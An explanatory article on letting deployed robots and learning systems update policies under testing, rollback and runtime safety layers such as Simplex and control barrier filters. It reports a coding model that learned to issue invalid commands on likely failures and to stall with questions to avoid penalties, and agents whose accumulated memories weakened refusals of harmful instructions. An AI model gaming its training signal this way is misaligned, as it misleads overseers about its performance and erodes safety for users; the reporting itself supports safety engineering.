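# Letting deployed robots and other learning systems update their policies under rollback, human review and audit

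## What it means to let a deployed system change its policy

Continual learning means repeatedly changing a machine's learned behaviour from new experience, without retraining it from scratch. The standard ISO/IEC 22989 uses a near-synonym, continuous learning, which it defines as "incremental training of an AI system" on an ongoing basis while the system operates, according to AKIT's *continuous learning (1)*, an entry in an Estonian technical dictionary. When the system is a robot, a vehicle, an aircraft or a medical device, a change for the worse can injure someone. The practical problem is how to let such a machine improve while people can still test, refuse and undo changes.

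A warehouse robot arm lifts goods out of bins and packs them into boxes. Its *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns camera images and joint readings into movements. A *version* is one fixed, identifiable state of that policy, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its settings, such as the maximum grip force. The arm runs version 12, the *incumbent*, which keeps dropping a soft pouch that the warehouse began stocking in spring. Engineers have therefore trained version 13, the *candidate*, on recordings of the failures. Replacing version 12 with version 13 is a *controlled update* if somebody has to propose the change, test it and approve it under a stated rule, and if the operator then monitors the new version, can go back to the old one and keeps a record throughout.

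### Four kinds of adaptation

"The arm learns on the job" can describe quite different arrangements, and they don't carry the same risks.

A frozen policy carries nothing over from one pick to the next. If version 12 receives the same images and joint readings in March and in September, it will choose its movements in the same way.

A policy can also adapt while its weights stay frozen, by consulting a memory or by inferring current conditions. Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*, built a small drone that infers the hidden wind. One network compresses the most recent stretch of flight into a few numbers that represent the wind, and the policy takes those numbers as an extra input. When the wind shifted to a direction covered in training, the drone was back on track in about one second, while a rival method that re-fits a model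 of the disturbance took about five. A warehouse arm could handle an unexpectedly heavy box the same way.

When a policy is replaced in discrete versions, the learning happens away from the working machine. Version 12 keeps packing while a copy trains elsewhere, and version 13 takes over at a definite moment.

Finally, the weights may change continuously while the system is in use. The arm adjusts its network after every pick, so by the end of the shift it is running on weights that nobody has tested.

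Updates count as discrete versions rather than continuous change if the weights stay fixed long enough for someone to test them before they control anything, however frequent the updates are. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the software company Cursor, describes a programming model that they retrain on users' reactions and can replace as often as every five hours. They run each new version through a set of tests before it goes live, so the updates are still discrete.

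Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, instead sort systems by whether the adaptation sits in the current session, an external store or the parameters. They leave out new releases by the developer because they are interested in systems that adapt automatically, but those releases are the main case for machines that can hurt people.

### Cases that are hard to place

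Suppose the arm's controller contains a gain, a number that sets how hard the motors push for each millimetre of position error, and a routine raises it as the gearbox wears. Control engineers have long used this technique, called adaptive control. Xing and colleagues credit one classical method with fast correction and stability guarantees, but note that the designer must fix the model structure beforehand. If the formula and the permitted range, say 0.8 to 1.2, were part of version 12 when engineers tested it, and they tested both ends of the range, then the system is still version 12 after the routine retunes the gain. Raising the upper limit to 2.0 creates a new version, even though the network's weights have not changed.

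The reverse also happens: weights can change during work without producing a new version in any useful sense. Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, put a small network inside a robot policy and let gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure, alter its "fast weights" W at every time step:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇‖f(K_t) − V_t‖²

Here f is the small network, K_t and V_t are two encodings of what the robot has just observed and done, and η sets the size of the step. The fast weights hold a compressed history of the run, and they start each run from the same learned values W_0. All other weights stay fixed. Engineers can therefore test and restore the starting values, the updating rule and the other weights as a package, which makes this closer to short-term memory than to continual learning. The tests have to last as long as the work. One of the group's tasks was a ten-stage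 assembly of about five minutes, and a thirty-second trial would reveal little about the fast weights in minute four.

Robots that store lessons as text are a harder case. In *RobotUse*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) had a language model direct a robot arm while a separate process reviewed the attempts and edited a written playbook of advice. The model's weights and the control code never changed, but the robot's behaviour did. In simulation, the number of tasks completed went from 19 to 22 out of 40 over successive revisions. On a real arm, they froze the playbook at the first success on each of three tasks and then ran 25 trials per task, all of which succeeded. Those results apply to the model together with that text, so adding a line to the playbook makes a new version of the system.

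Such lines can be sensible. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), after a robot swung the rear of its base into a cabinet, the agent checked every later base move against the area the base would sweep. When lifting from a squat overloaded a wrist, the operator told the agent to stand up first, and the agent kept that correction as a rule. As *Teach and Grow* (2026) explains, an operator can read a text memory, correct a rule that generalises too far, or forbid a particular recovery move. Doing the same to a lesson stored in weights is much harder.

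A memory that people can read can still make an agent less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let language-model agents build up a memory from harmless chores in a simulated household and then gave them harmful instructions. All seven models became less safe, though their weights had not changed. For one, DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate of harmful instructions rose from 24.5% to 36.4%. Padding the prompt to the same length with other text left the rates close to where they began, so the increase came from the content of the memories, which recorded how to complete tasks but hardly ever when to refuse. The change can also be sudden. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent whose safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. These results come from simulated agents, not warehouse arms, but they are reason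 enough to count stored lessons as part of a system's version.

### Why update at all, and what an update can break

A robot arm that never changes gets worse at its job as its gripper pads wear smooth, its camera shifts on its bracket, and suppliers redesign their packaging. Engineers use the term *drift* for gradual change in the environment, the hardware or the policy that makes earlier test results less reliable. Xing and colleagues list wind, payload, battery state and worn hardware among the sources of drift in robots, and they object to training once and deploying forever. To test further learning, they cut one of their drone's propellers. Tracking error fell from 52 cm to 24 cm within two rounds of retraining on real flights, and later to 12 cm.

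The other reason to update a deployed policy is to stop it repeating mistakes. Without a change, version 12 will drop the pouch tomorrow exactly as it did today. *F4R* (2026) describes one way to use such failures. Software identifies and diagnoses a failed attempt, rebuilds it as a simulated tabletop scene, improves the policy there and returns it to the real robot, where new failures start the next round. On four real manipulation tasks, the resulting policies succeeded 90% of the time under unfamiliar conditions, 18.75 percentage points better than a baseline with the same budget.

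The best-known danger is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task erases skills the network already had. Researchers have written about it since 1989, and it still occurs. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a large pretrained robot model that turns images and written instructions into movements and trained it on five single-arm tasks, one after another. Separate models, each trained on one task, averaged 86.9 points out of 100. The sequentially trained model averaged 31.4 after the fifth task, scoring 85 on that task, 20 on the first and 0 on the second.

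Mixing some old demonstrations into the new training, a method called *replay*, raised the average to 97.2. Storing 2% of the demonstrations was enough to stop the forgetting on average, but much of it returned when only 5% of training batches drew on the store.

Liu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*. In simulation, large pretrained models with a little replay forgot far less than small models trained from scratch, and a few further training steps brought back skills that seemed lost. But the same models forgot badly without any replay. Zhu and colleagues also suspect that simulated benchmarks understate forgetting, since the tasks resemble one another and may already have appeared in pretraining. Both papers support keeping the old data, which is the most important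 lesson for an operator. Even if a few training steps would restore a lost skill, a deployed robot will perform the task badly until that training is done.

Learning from bad feedback is less dramatic and probably harder to notice. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded training examples in which their model had issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts then didn't count against it. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Similarly, if a warehouse arm's training data left out every pick it abandoned, the arm could learn to abandon difficult picks, and its measured drop rate would improve.

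### The argument that evaluations expire

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January 2026 post *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, Fazl Barez bases an argument about testing on such worries. Barez writes about language models, but the reasoning also applies to the arm.

The argument starts from the premise that an evaluation describes the system the evaluators tested. If engineers put version 12 through two thousand picks beside a dummy hand, their report covers version 12. The second premise is that a system that learns in service becomes a different system. Evaluators receive a model M, and users get M′, then M″, and so on. The evaluation therefore expires, and Barez speaks of its half-life. This can happen without an attack. In one of the post's scenarios, users who protest at a coding assistant's refusals mostly have legitimate reasons,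 so an assistant that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less. Constant testing may not help either, because the tests become part of what the system learns from.

The conclusion is right, but "expires" should mean only that relying on the report is no longer justified. Different weights do not always produce different behaviour, and a tiny change might leave every finding in the report true, but nobody knows which findings still hold without fresh tests. Among other remedies, Barez suggests limiting how far a system may move from its evaluated state before it is re-tested, though he concedes that none of his remedies is fully developed.

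The post is also too generous to frozen physical machines, because it treats their evaluations as valid until the next update. Once its gripper pads wear down, version 12 is no longer quite the machine the engineers tested. The post sets memory aside as a different and easier matter because a stored document can be deleted, but the household experiments make that hard to accept. Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, do count stored memory as a form of continual learning.

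The obvious way to give evaluators a fixed system again is to update in discrete versions, so that version 13 doesn't change during its tests or afterwards in service. Barez makes the same point about today's language models. Pacchiardi and colleagues think that testing after every learning step is feasible for systems with well-defined tasks, but not for general-purpose systems that adapt separately to each user. A robot arm that handles a known list of goods is much closer to the first kind.

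Testing each candidate policy on physical robots slows updates. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, needed 202 minutes for 180 physical trials, a little over a minute each. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), manipulation studies often stop at 10 to 60 trials. Sixty trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 5%. Ruling out failure rates above one in a thousand takes roughly 3,000 trials without a failure, or 56 hours at RoboDojo's pace, for each candidate. Simulation is cheaper, but *XPolicyLab* (2026) found that real-world rankings of policies only partly match simulated ones, and it identifies the cost of physical trials as the current bottleneck.

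Meanwhile version 12 goes on dropping pouches. Nor could any release procedure keep up with a gust of wind or a heavy box, which call for a response within a second or so. Quick adjustments therefore have to happen inside a version, within limits that the tests covered, and slower learning can wait for the next one. For the arm, a controlled update has six steps, and the operator keeps a record of each:

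1. Propose: engineers submit version 13 and state what they changed and why.
2. Test: they check it against version 12, on old goods as well as the new pouch.
3. Approve: a named person accepts or refuses it under a rule written beforehand.
4. Release: version 13 takes control, on a few arms first.
5. Watch: staff track drops, collisions and human takeovers.
6. Revert or keep: the operator returns to version 12, or makes version 13 the new incumbent.

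## How robot fleets learn while they work

In two experiments published in 2026, fleets of robots learned from their own work and received new policies while they ran. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot took part in both. Both fleets improved a great deal within hours, but neither published design requires a new policy to pass a test before the robots receive it, or includes a way to restore an older policy if the new one turns out worse.

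### Learning While Deploying

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on 16 two-armed robots at once. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Four of the robots handled four grocery tasks, such as restocking a freezer and putting misplaced items back. The other twelve worked in groups of three, brewing Gongfu tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box. Each of these longer jobs takes three to five minutes and has five to eight stages.

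The group first trained the policy on 652.5 hours of stored data. Human demonstrations made up about half of it, and the rest came from the attempts of earlier policies and from operators deliberately exploring ways to fail. Then the robots went to work for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of new data, in this loop:

1. Each robot acts on the current policy, which plans one second of movement at a time.
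2. An operator who sees an attempt going wrong can take over.
3. When the attempt ends, it earns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the robot uploads the whole episode, including any human corrections, to a shared buffer.
4. A central learner trains on a mixture of new episodes and stored data, about half of each. It first updates its estimate of how promising each movement is, and then shifts the policy towards the promising ones.
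5. After every 50 training steps, the learner sends the new policy to all 16 robots, which load it when their current episode ends.

In an eight-hour run, the group measured a typical delay of 41 seconds for an episode to reach the learner and 38 seconds for a new policy to reach a robot. A bad behavior learned from one robot's data could therefore spread to the other fifteen within minutes.

Step 4 is difficult because an attempt at making tea yields a single number after about four minutes, and the learner has to work out which of some 240 one-second movements deserve the credit. It trains a network called a critic, written Q(s, a), to estimate how well the attempt will turn out if the robot makes movement a in situation s. The critic learns partly from its own estimates for the next moment. Its training target is:

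y = r + γ^H × Quantile_τ[V(s′)]

Here r is the reward during the movement, which is nearly always 0, and s′ is the situation one second later. The factor γ = 0.9999 slightly discounts the future at each of the H = 30 control steps in that second. V(s′) is the distribution of the critic's ratings of the movements that robots or people have made in such a situation, and the quantile is one value from that distribution.

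Suppose the data contain ten movements from s′, seven rated 0.2 and three rated 0.8. The average is 0.38. With τ = 0.9, the target uses 0.8, since a few attempts show that the robot can do well from there. With τ = 0.6, it uses 0.2. During online learning, Wang and colleagues start τ at 0.9 and lower it by up to 0.3 where the ratings are widely scattered, because the critic's estimate is uncertain there. On the long tasks, this method scored 0.91, compared with 0.78 for a version that estimated a single number instead of a spread.

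The policy then moves towards a target of its own:

π\*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

π_β is a reference policy that the group trained on human demonstrations and then froze. The target π\* takes the probability that the reference gives to each movement and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the critic's rating. With the group's setting of λ = 2, a movement rated 1 gains a factor of about 1.65 over a movement rated 0. A movement that the reference would almost never make therefore remains very unlikely, even if the critic gives it top marks.

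Because the reference never changes, every update pulls the policy towards the same human demonstrations. This should limit how far the policy drifts, but it is a weak guarantee of safety. The network only approximates its target, and a movement that is common in demonstrations can still do harm at the wrong moment, such as pouring hot water while someone's hand is over the cup. The reward won't discourage such harm either, because it is 1 whether the robot slams the kettle down or sets it down gently, as long as it serves the tea. The discount also favours speed, since a success four minutes away counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

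### What the score of 0.95 means

Wang and colleagues compared their method with training on demonstrations alone and with two earlier methods that learn from robots' experience. HG-DAgger relies on human experts to take over when they see fit and trains the policy on the results. RECAP alternates between collecting a batch of experience and retraining. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues developed it at the company Physical Intelligence and described it in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025).

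| Training method | Four long tasks | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, stored data only | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, with four hours online | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The paper's abstract misleadingly describes the 0.95 as an average success rate of 95%. On the grocery tasks, an attempt either succeeded or failed. On the long tasks, trained evaluators scored every stage: 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a small flaw or a single retry, and 0 for failure after several attempts. The task score is the average over stages. A robot that cleanly completes seven of eight stages and then drops the cup scores 0.875, even though it failed to serve the tea. So the 0.91 on the long tasks doesn't mean that 91% of attempts succeeded.

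The comparison between methods is more reliable, because the evaluators used the same rubric throughout. In that comparison, only about half of the improvement on long tasks came from learning in service. Better use of old data, including failures, raised the score from 0.68 to 0.79, and learning from the four hours of work raised it to 0.91.

### Failures that choose which successes to copy

Operators who correct robots are expensive, and a fleet six times as large would presumably need many more of them. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to do without the corrections, using a method called Collective Experience Learning. People still label each episode as a success or a failure, reset the scene and watch for danger, but they no longer show the robot what to do. The group used up to 96 robots at one site and trained a separate policy for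 each of five tasks. Every policy had already learned from human demonstrations and corrections before this stage.

A robot can't improve by copying everything it does because, as Physical Intelligence explains in its account of RECAP, it would learn to keep making the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues have the robot copy only successful episodes, and use the failures to decide which parts of those episodes it should practice most.

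Take phone packaging, in which a robot puts a phone and its accessories into a box and closes the lid. Suppose the lid topples over. The software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the recorded end of the failure. It then searches the successful episodes for stretches in which the scene looked similar and the arms were in similar positions, allowing for differences in pace. It typically keeps the ten closest matches, adds a second on either side, and raises the weight of every movement inside them:

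new weight = 0.88 × old weight + overlap

The overlap is the share of the movement that falls inside a matched stretch, summed over all matches. Training draws movements in proportion to their weights, so if lids keep toppling, the policy gets more and more practice on successful lid placements. When the failures shift to another step, the old weights shrink by 12% with each new search. The policy never trains on the failed movements.

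The largest run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour for lunch, and produced 9,834 episodes. Success on phone packaging rose from 79.2% (95 of 120 trials) to 98.3% (118 of 120). The group ran those trials on two robots that had contributed no training data, a good precaution because even robots of the same model differ in calibration and wear. Scoring was also stricter than in the tea experiment. The robot had to complete every step in order without help, and a third empty grasp in a row ended the trial. Six people operating the robots remotely averaged 75% on the same task, with individual scores from 25% to 95%.

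### Training that made the policy worse

The group repeated the training with fleets of different sizes. Each robot collected experience for the same length of time, so the smaller fleets had less to learn from.

| Task | Starting policy | After learning with the smallest fleet | After learning with the largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
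| Clothes folding | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Phone charging | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Stool assembly | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Phone packaging | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

In all five tasks, the smallest fleet ended up with a worse policy than it started with. For flowers and clothes, the difference is two or three trials out of 120, which could easily be chance. The drops in phone charging and phone packaging are much too large to be chance. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to match the failures they encounter. For an operator with four robots, the smallest fleet's results are more relevant than the headline result from 96 robots.

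The method is also sensitive to its settings. With 16 robots, phone packaging reached 86.7%. When the group switched off the search and let the policy copy successes at random, it fell to 64.2%, fifteen points below the starting policy. Sending out new weights every 100 training steps instead of every 500 gave 75.0%, also below the start, so faster updating isn't always better, even when only performance matters.

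The worst regression came from the earlier stage, when people still corrected the robots. After the policy was trained on corrections from a single robot, its success rate at stool assembly on the two test robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the policy had overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. If so, it may still have performed well on the robot that supplied the corrections.

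### What controls the two systems contain

The published algorithm for Learning While Deploying has no check between training and release. The learner draws a batch, updates the critic and the policy, and every fifty steps sends the latest policy to each robot. In *SOP* (2026), which describes the underlying fleet system, the learner likewise updates the policy and streams it to all robots. The appendices to Wang and colleagues' paper cover training settings, baselines and data delivery, but do not describe an acceptance test or a rollback. The numbered snapshots they mention are of the training data, not the policy.

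Collective Experience Learning is similar. The system sends out new weights every 500 steps, and the paper used the 120-trial tests to evaluate the finished policies. The system regularly saves its training state and reloads the latest copy after a crash. This prevents a power cut from erasing hours of computation, but it doesn't protect against a bad update, because the latest copy would contain that update too.

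Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that the framework "does not explicitly model execution safety". Operators monitored the robots in the 96-robot run, and the faults Yu and colleagues describe include triggered joint limits, so the robots evidently had some protection outside the learned policy. Neither paper describes a cap on speed or force that would apply regardless of which policy was running.

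Both systems have partial safeguards. During online learning, Wang and colleagues freeze the part of the policy that interprets images and instructions, and update only the part that generates movements. An update therefore can't damage the robot's ability to recognise a carton, though it can still change how hard the robot grips it. Judging by the replay experiments, mixing in stored data should also reduce forgetting. And because the robots load new weights only between episodes, the policy doesn't change partway through a task.

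Yu and colleagues' robots get their movements from cloud servers, which receive new weights while the robots are working. The system tags each server's reply with the version of the weights that produced it, but Yu and colleagues don't say that a robot keeps one version until its episode ends. If a robot's control software crashes and restarts, the system discards any movement it had computed for the earlier situation, because the arm could otherwise act on a scene that no longer exists.

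Testing each version before release would probably not have been too slow for a large fleet. The 96 robots finished about 24 episodes a minute, so the whole fleet could run 120 labelled trials in five minutes, and a tenth of it could run them in 50. Training took seven to eight hours. If it used all 10,000 steps of its learning schedule, new weights went out every 20 to 25 minutes. Testing each version on a tenth of the fleet would therefore have reduced releases from about three an hour to one.

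The experiments with 16 robots give a rough idea of how much that delay would lower the success rate. Updating every 1,500 steps, a little over an hour at the same pace, gave 80.0% success, compared with 86.7% for the usual 500. The difference is eight trials out of 120, so the true loss might be smaller or zero. The delay seems worth accepting to catch a fall in success to 50.8%.

### Learning in rounds

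RECAP leaves room to test each policy update, though apparently not by design, because the robots run one policy while they collect a batch of attempts. People label each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes correct the robot. A value network then learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with an extra text input that marks each movement as better or worse than a threshold. Corrections by human experts are always marked "better". During deployment, the robot always gets the "better" label.

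Amin and colleagues start each round of training from the original pretrained model because they found this helped avoid drift over several rounds. A flaw in one version's weights therefore does not pass directly to the next, although bad data would. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. A single round was often enough for a large gain.

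This cycle of collecting, training and deploying prevents the robots from using new experience immediately. That delay is the design's best feature for the people responsible for the robots' safety, though Wang and colleagues regard it as a weakness. The evidence that RECAP learns less well is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from rival groups' own versions of the method. Yu and colleagues, for instance, ran only one round, and their version reached 75.0% on phone packaging, below the policy it started from.

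The drone that infers hidden wind, described earlier, learns in rounds as well. Xing and colleagues collect real flights and use them to correct a physics model:

predicted next state = f(s, a) + D(s, a, z)

The function f is the standard physics of a rigid drone, D is a learned correction, and z is a short numerical summary of the wind or other hidden condition. The group then freezes this model and trains the policy inside it on simulated flights, each with a different z, so that training covers many kinds of wind. The group also keeps the data from old flights. Over repeated rounds on the real drone, tracking error fell from about 41 cm to about 9 cm.

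A learned simulator can be a convenient place to test a candidate policy before it flies, but the test needs data that played no part in training. Xing and colleagues used a motion-capture system to get precise positions, and they warn that noisier onboard sensors could cause the model to treat measurement error as real forces and produce a wrong update. A policy trained on that error would then pass a test in a simulator that contains it.

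*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a learning loop that includes such a test. In its example, a robot has trouble with drawers at one site and people take over. Engineers turn the takeovers into training data and retrain the policy. They then compare it with the frozen previous version on drawers it has never trained on, both at the site where it failed and at others. Testing at other sites would expose a policy like the stool assembler that learned from a single robot.

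### Learning on customers' premises

The fleet experiments were research trials with staff on hand. *Learning while Deploying* (2026), AgiBot's own account of the first experiment, presents learning across homes, shops and factories as something for the future. So does the robot maker Humanoid, which writes that every deployed robot "could eventually become part of the learning system".

One obstacle is knowing whether the robot succeeded. According to *Physical AI*, such loops have worked best where success is easy to detect, as in grasping, where a robot can check for itself whether it is holding something. In the 96-robot run, people judged the outcome of each episode and reset the scene, which a household won't do for its kitchen robot.

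Some robot learning has reached working sites. Amin and colleagues ran their policies for 13 hours of espresso making and for more than two hours of folding laundry in an unfamiliar home, and their robots assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. The Robot Report describes how Reimagine Robotics trained robots to tend 3D printers overnight at a plastics business, whose staff then used the platform to automate washing, curing and drying. In that case, people taught the robots new jobs, which is different from a fleet updating its own policy as it works.

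The closest case is a November 2025 pilot at the manufacturer Longcheer Technology. *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (The Robot Report, 2025) describes it as AgiBot's first use of real-world reinforcement learning on an active production line, though Ubergizmo (2025) refers to "near-production conditions". *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics* (Payne, 2025) reports that the robots can learn a new skill on the factory floor within tens of minutes. According to Ubergizmo, a trained robot works on its own and retrains only when the product or the surroundings change. Such updates are much less frequent than one every 50 training steps, and they give the factory an obvious time to test the new policy before restarting the line.

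## Safety limits that hold whichever policy version is running

A bad update is much less dangerous when a limit on speed or force holds whatever the robot learns. Both fleet experiments lacked such a limit in their published designs. If the warehouse arm's motor drives cut out above a fixed speed, neither version 12 nor version 13 can swing the arm faster than that. A machine's *safety envelope* is the set of states it may be in and actions it may take. A layer outside the policy enforces the envelope whichever version is running, and no policy update can alter that layer.

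A single speed cap is too crude for most machines. A mobile robot can safely drive at 2 m/s down an empty aisle, but not towards a shelf one metre away. The layer therefore has to account for the situation, and it needs a safe action to take when the policy proposes a dangerous one.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind began as a way to install updates. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that left a proven improvement unused because the last change to its control code had halted the whole process. The usual protection, having several computers vote on every command, doesn't help with updates. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, and if they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the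 one still running the old software.

The Simplex architecture instead combines two controllers. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine, although nobody has proved it safe. The *fallback controller* is simple enough for engineers to verify. A decision module chooses between them. Under the rule Sha (2008) gives in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the module rejects any command that might make the machine unstable and accepts all others. The module only has to check whether the fallback controller could still rescue the machine after a command, not whether the command is a good one.

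The rule therefore suits components that nobody can verify. One of Sha's examples is a morphine pump that a hospital patient controls with a button, which has to be safe however often the patient presses it. In a demonstration with an inverted pendulum, Sha and colleagues invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. The audience's changes could improve the pendulum's control but not make it worse. Sha also cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The new controller should keep the aircraft within the region the old one can handle.

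The decision module must switch well before the machine reaches danger. As Foo explains in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a seminar summary of Sha's 2001 article of that name, waiting for the limit itself is like trying to prevent a crash by stopping a car just before it hits the wall. Suppose a mobile robot drives at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and takes 0.1 seconds to react:

distance covered during the delay = 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m

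braking distance = v² / (2a) = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1.0 m

The robot needs 1.2 m to stop, so the switch has to happen before an obstacle is that close. If the module checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 m between checks, so the threshold should be at least 1.4 m plus whatever clearance the operator wants. At 1 m/s the stopping distance is only 0.35 m, so a slower robot can work much closer to the shelves.

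The fallback controller in this example only brakes, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes simple halt procedures as typical. The threshold calculation uses speed, deceleration and delay but nothing about the policy, so the same threshold works for version 12, version 13 and a network with random weights.

The safety limits hold only if a faulty new version can't interfere with the safety layer. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have planned for. In the 1995 design, new software could reach the rest of the system only through the safety unit. Engineers could also give the safety unit priority on the processor so that a new module stuck in a loop wouldn't delay it. On a learning robot, the process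 that installs new weights should likewise not have permission to change the limits, the decision module or the fallback controller.

### Giving control back to the learned policy

In the original Simplex design, a rejected controller stays off until somebody turns it back on. A warehouse that used it might end the day with half its robots on their fallback controllers. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, retrain the learned controller after a switch and then return control to it. They tried this on a simulated rover that has to cross a field of 12 round obstacles to reach a target:

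1. Every 0.1 seconds, the decision module simulates the network's proposed acceleration one step ahead. If the rover would end up closer to an obstacle than its braking distance plus 21 cm, the fallback controller takes over.
2. The fallback controller brakes, turns the rover to a clear heading and drives it away.
3. Meanwhile the network keeps proposing accelerations that the rover doesn't carry out. A simulator works out what each would have done, and the learning algorithm updates the network, with a heavy penalty for any proposal that would have triggered a switch.
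4. The network regains control once the nearest obstacle is at least 81 cm away. At top speed the switch to the fallback happens at 41 cm, and the gap between the two distances stops control from flickering back and forth.

The fallback controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and those runs produced about 71,000 updates to the network. Phan and colleagues tested the network by itself from 1,000 starting points, before and after this retraining. The number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less, presumably because the 71,000 updates came from situations in which the network had gone wrong.

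The rover didn't improve steadily. After the first 20,000 updates, 49 test runs ran out of time, up from 35, and the average score was lower. The rover had the fallback controller throughout retraining, so a temporarily worse policy could waste time but shouldn't have caused a collision. It still needed the controller at the end of retraining, since 8 unsafe runs per thousand is a lot for a machine that works near people. The obstacles were also in the same places during training and testing.

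Phan and colleagues used a simulated pendulum to compare two ways of retraining a network when a fallback controller replaces its unsafe actions. Networks penalized for their own unsafe proposals proposed an unrecoverable action in none of the test runs, while networks trained to copy the fallback controller's actions did so in all 1,000.

In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) add the fallback's actions to the training data and report faster and steadier learning. They compared this with learning that had no fallback, so the result doesn't show that copying the fallback's actions works better than penalties. Their learner also had an easier task, because it started with a policy trained in simulation and only adjusted the commands of a fixed, physics-based controller.

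Cao and colleagues' experiment is valuable because it used a real four-legged robot. The fallback controller takes over when the robot nears its safety limits, keeps control for ten time steps and then hands it back. Both controllers compute commands continuously, so the fallback's command is ready when needed. The team reports that the robot stayed within those limits from its first 15-second run, while unprotected versions did not stay safe. After 20 runs, or five minutes of walking, the team switched the fallback off and the robot still walked safely.

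The paper calls this "lifetime safety" and claims tolerance of "unknown unknowns", which is too strong. Its proof assumes a bound on how sharply the real robot's behaviour can depart from the fallback's physics model, and a patch of ice might break that assumption. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) describes a later system that updates the physics model in real time to suit the surroundings, though the tests were in simulation. These updates could make the fallback more reliable, but they also change part of the safety layer while the robot is in service. Engineers would have to test the updating rule and its permitted range as part of the layer, as with the self-adjusting motor gain.

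### Correcting actions instead of switching controllers

A *shield*, also called a safety filter, checks each action the policy proposes and replaces only the unsafe ones. The replacement can be any safe action, though a small correction disrupts the task less. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) changes a robot's movement as little as possible and triggers an emergency stop if no safe movement exists.

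Many filters calculate the correction with a *control barrier function*. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state x that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, give the condition that every action a must meet:

ḣ(x, a) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes if the machine takes the action, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so a machine that starts in the safe region stays there. At each step the filter looks for the permitted action ã closest to the one the policy proposed:

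minimise ‖ã − a‖² subject to ḣ(x, ã) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

For the mobile robot, let h be its distance from an obstacle minus a margin of 0.5 m, let the action be its speed v, and let α(h) = 1 × h, in metres per second. Driving straight at the obstacle reduces h at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ h. The robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when it is 2.5 m from the obstacle and up to 1 m/s at 1.5 m, and it must stop at 0.5 m. If the policy outputs 2 m/s at 1.5 m, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s. If the policy steers the robot along the obstacle instead of towards it, the filter changes nothing.

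α must not require harder braking than the robot can manage. Following v = h from 2 m/s requires a deceleration of 2 m/s², which is this robot's maximum. With α(h) = 4 × h, the filter would allow 2 m/s until the robot was 1 m from the obstacle, but the robot needs 1.2 m to stop. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, state the corresponding condition for robot arms, which is that the guarantee carries over to the real machine only if its motors follow the commanded speeds closely enough.

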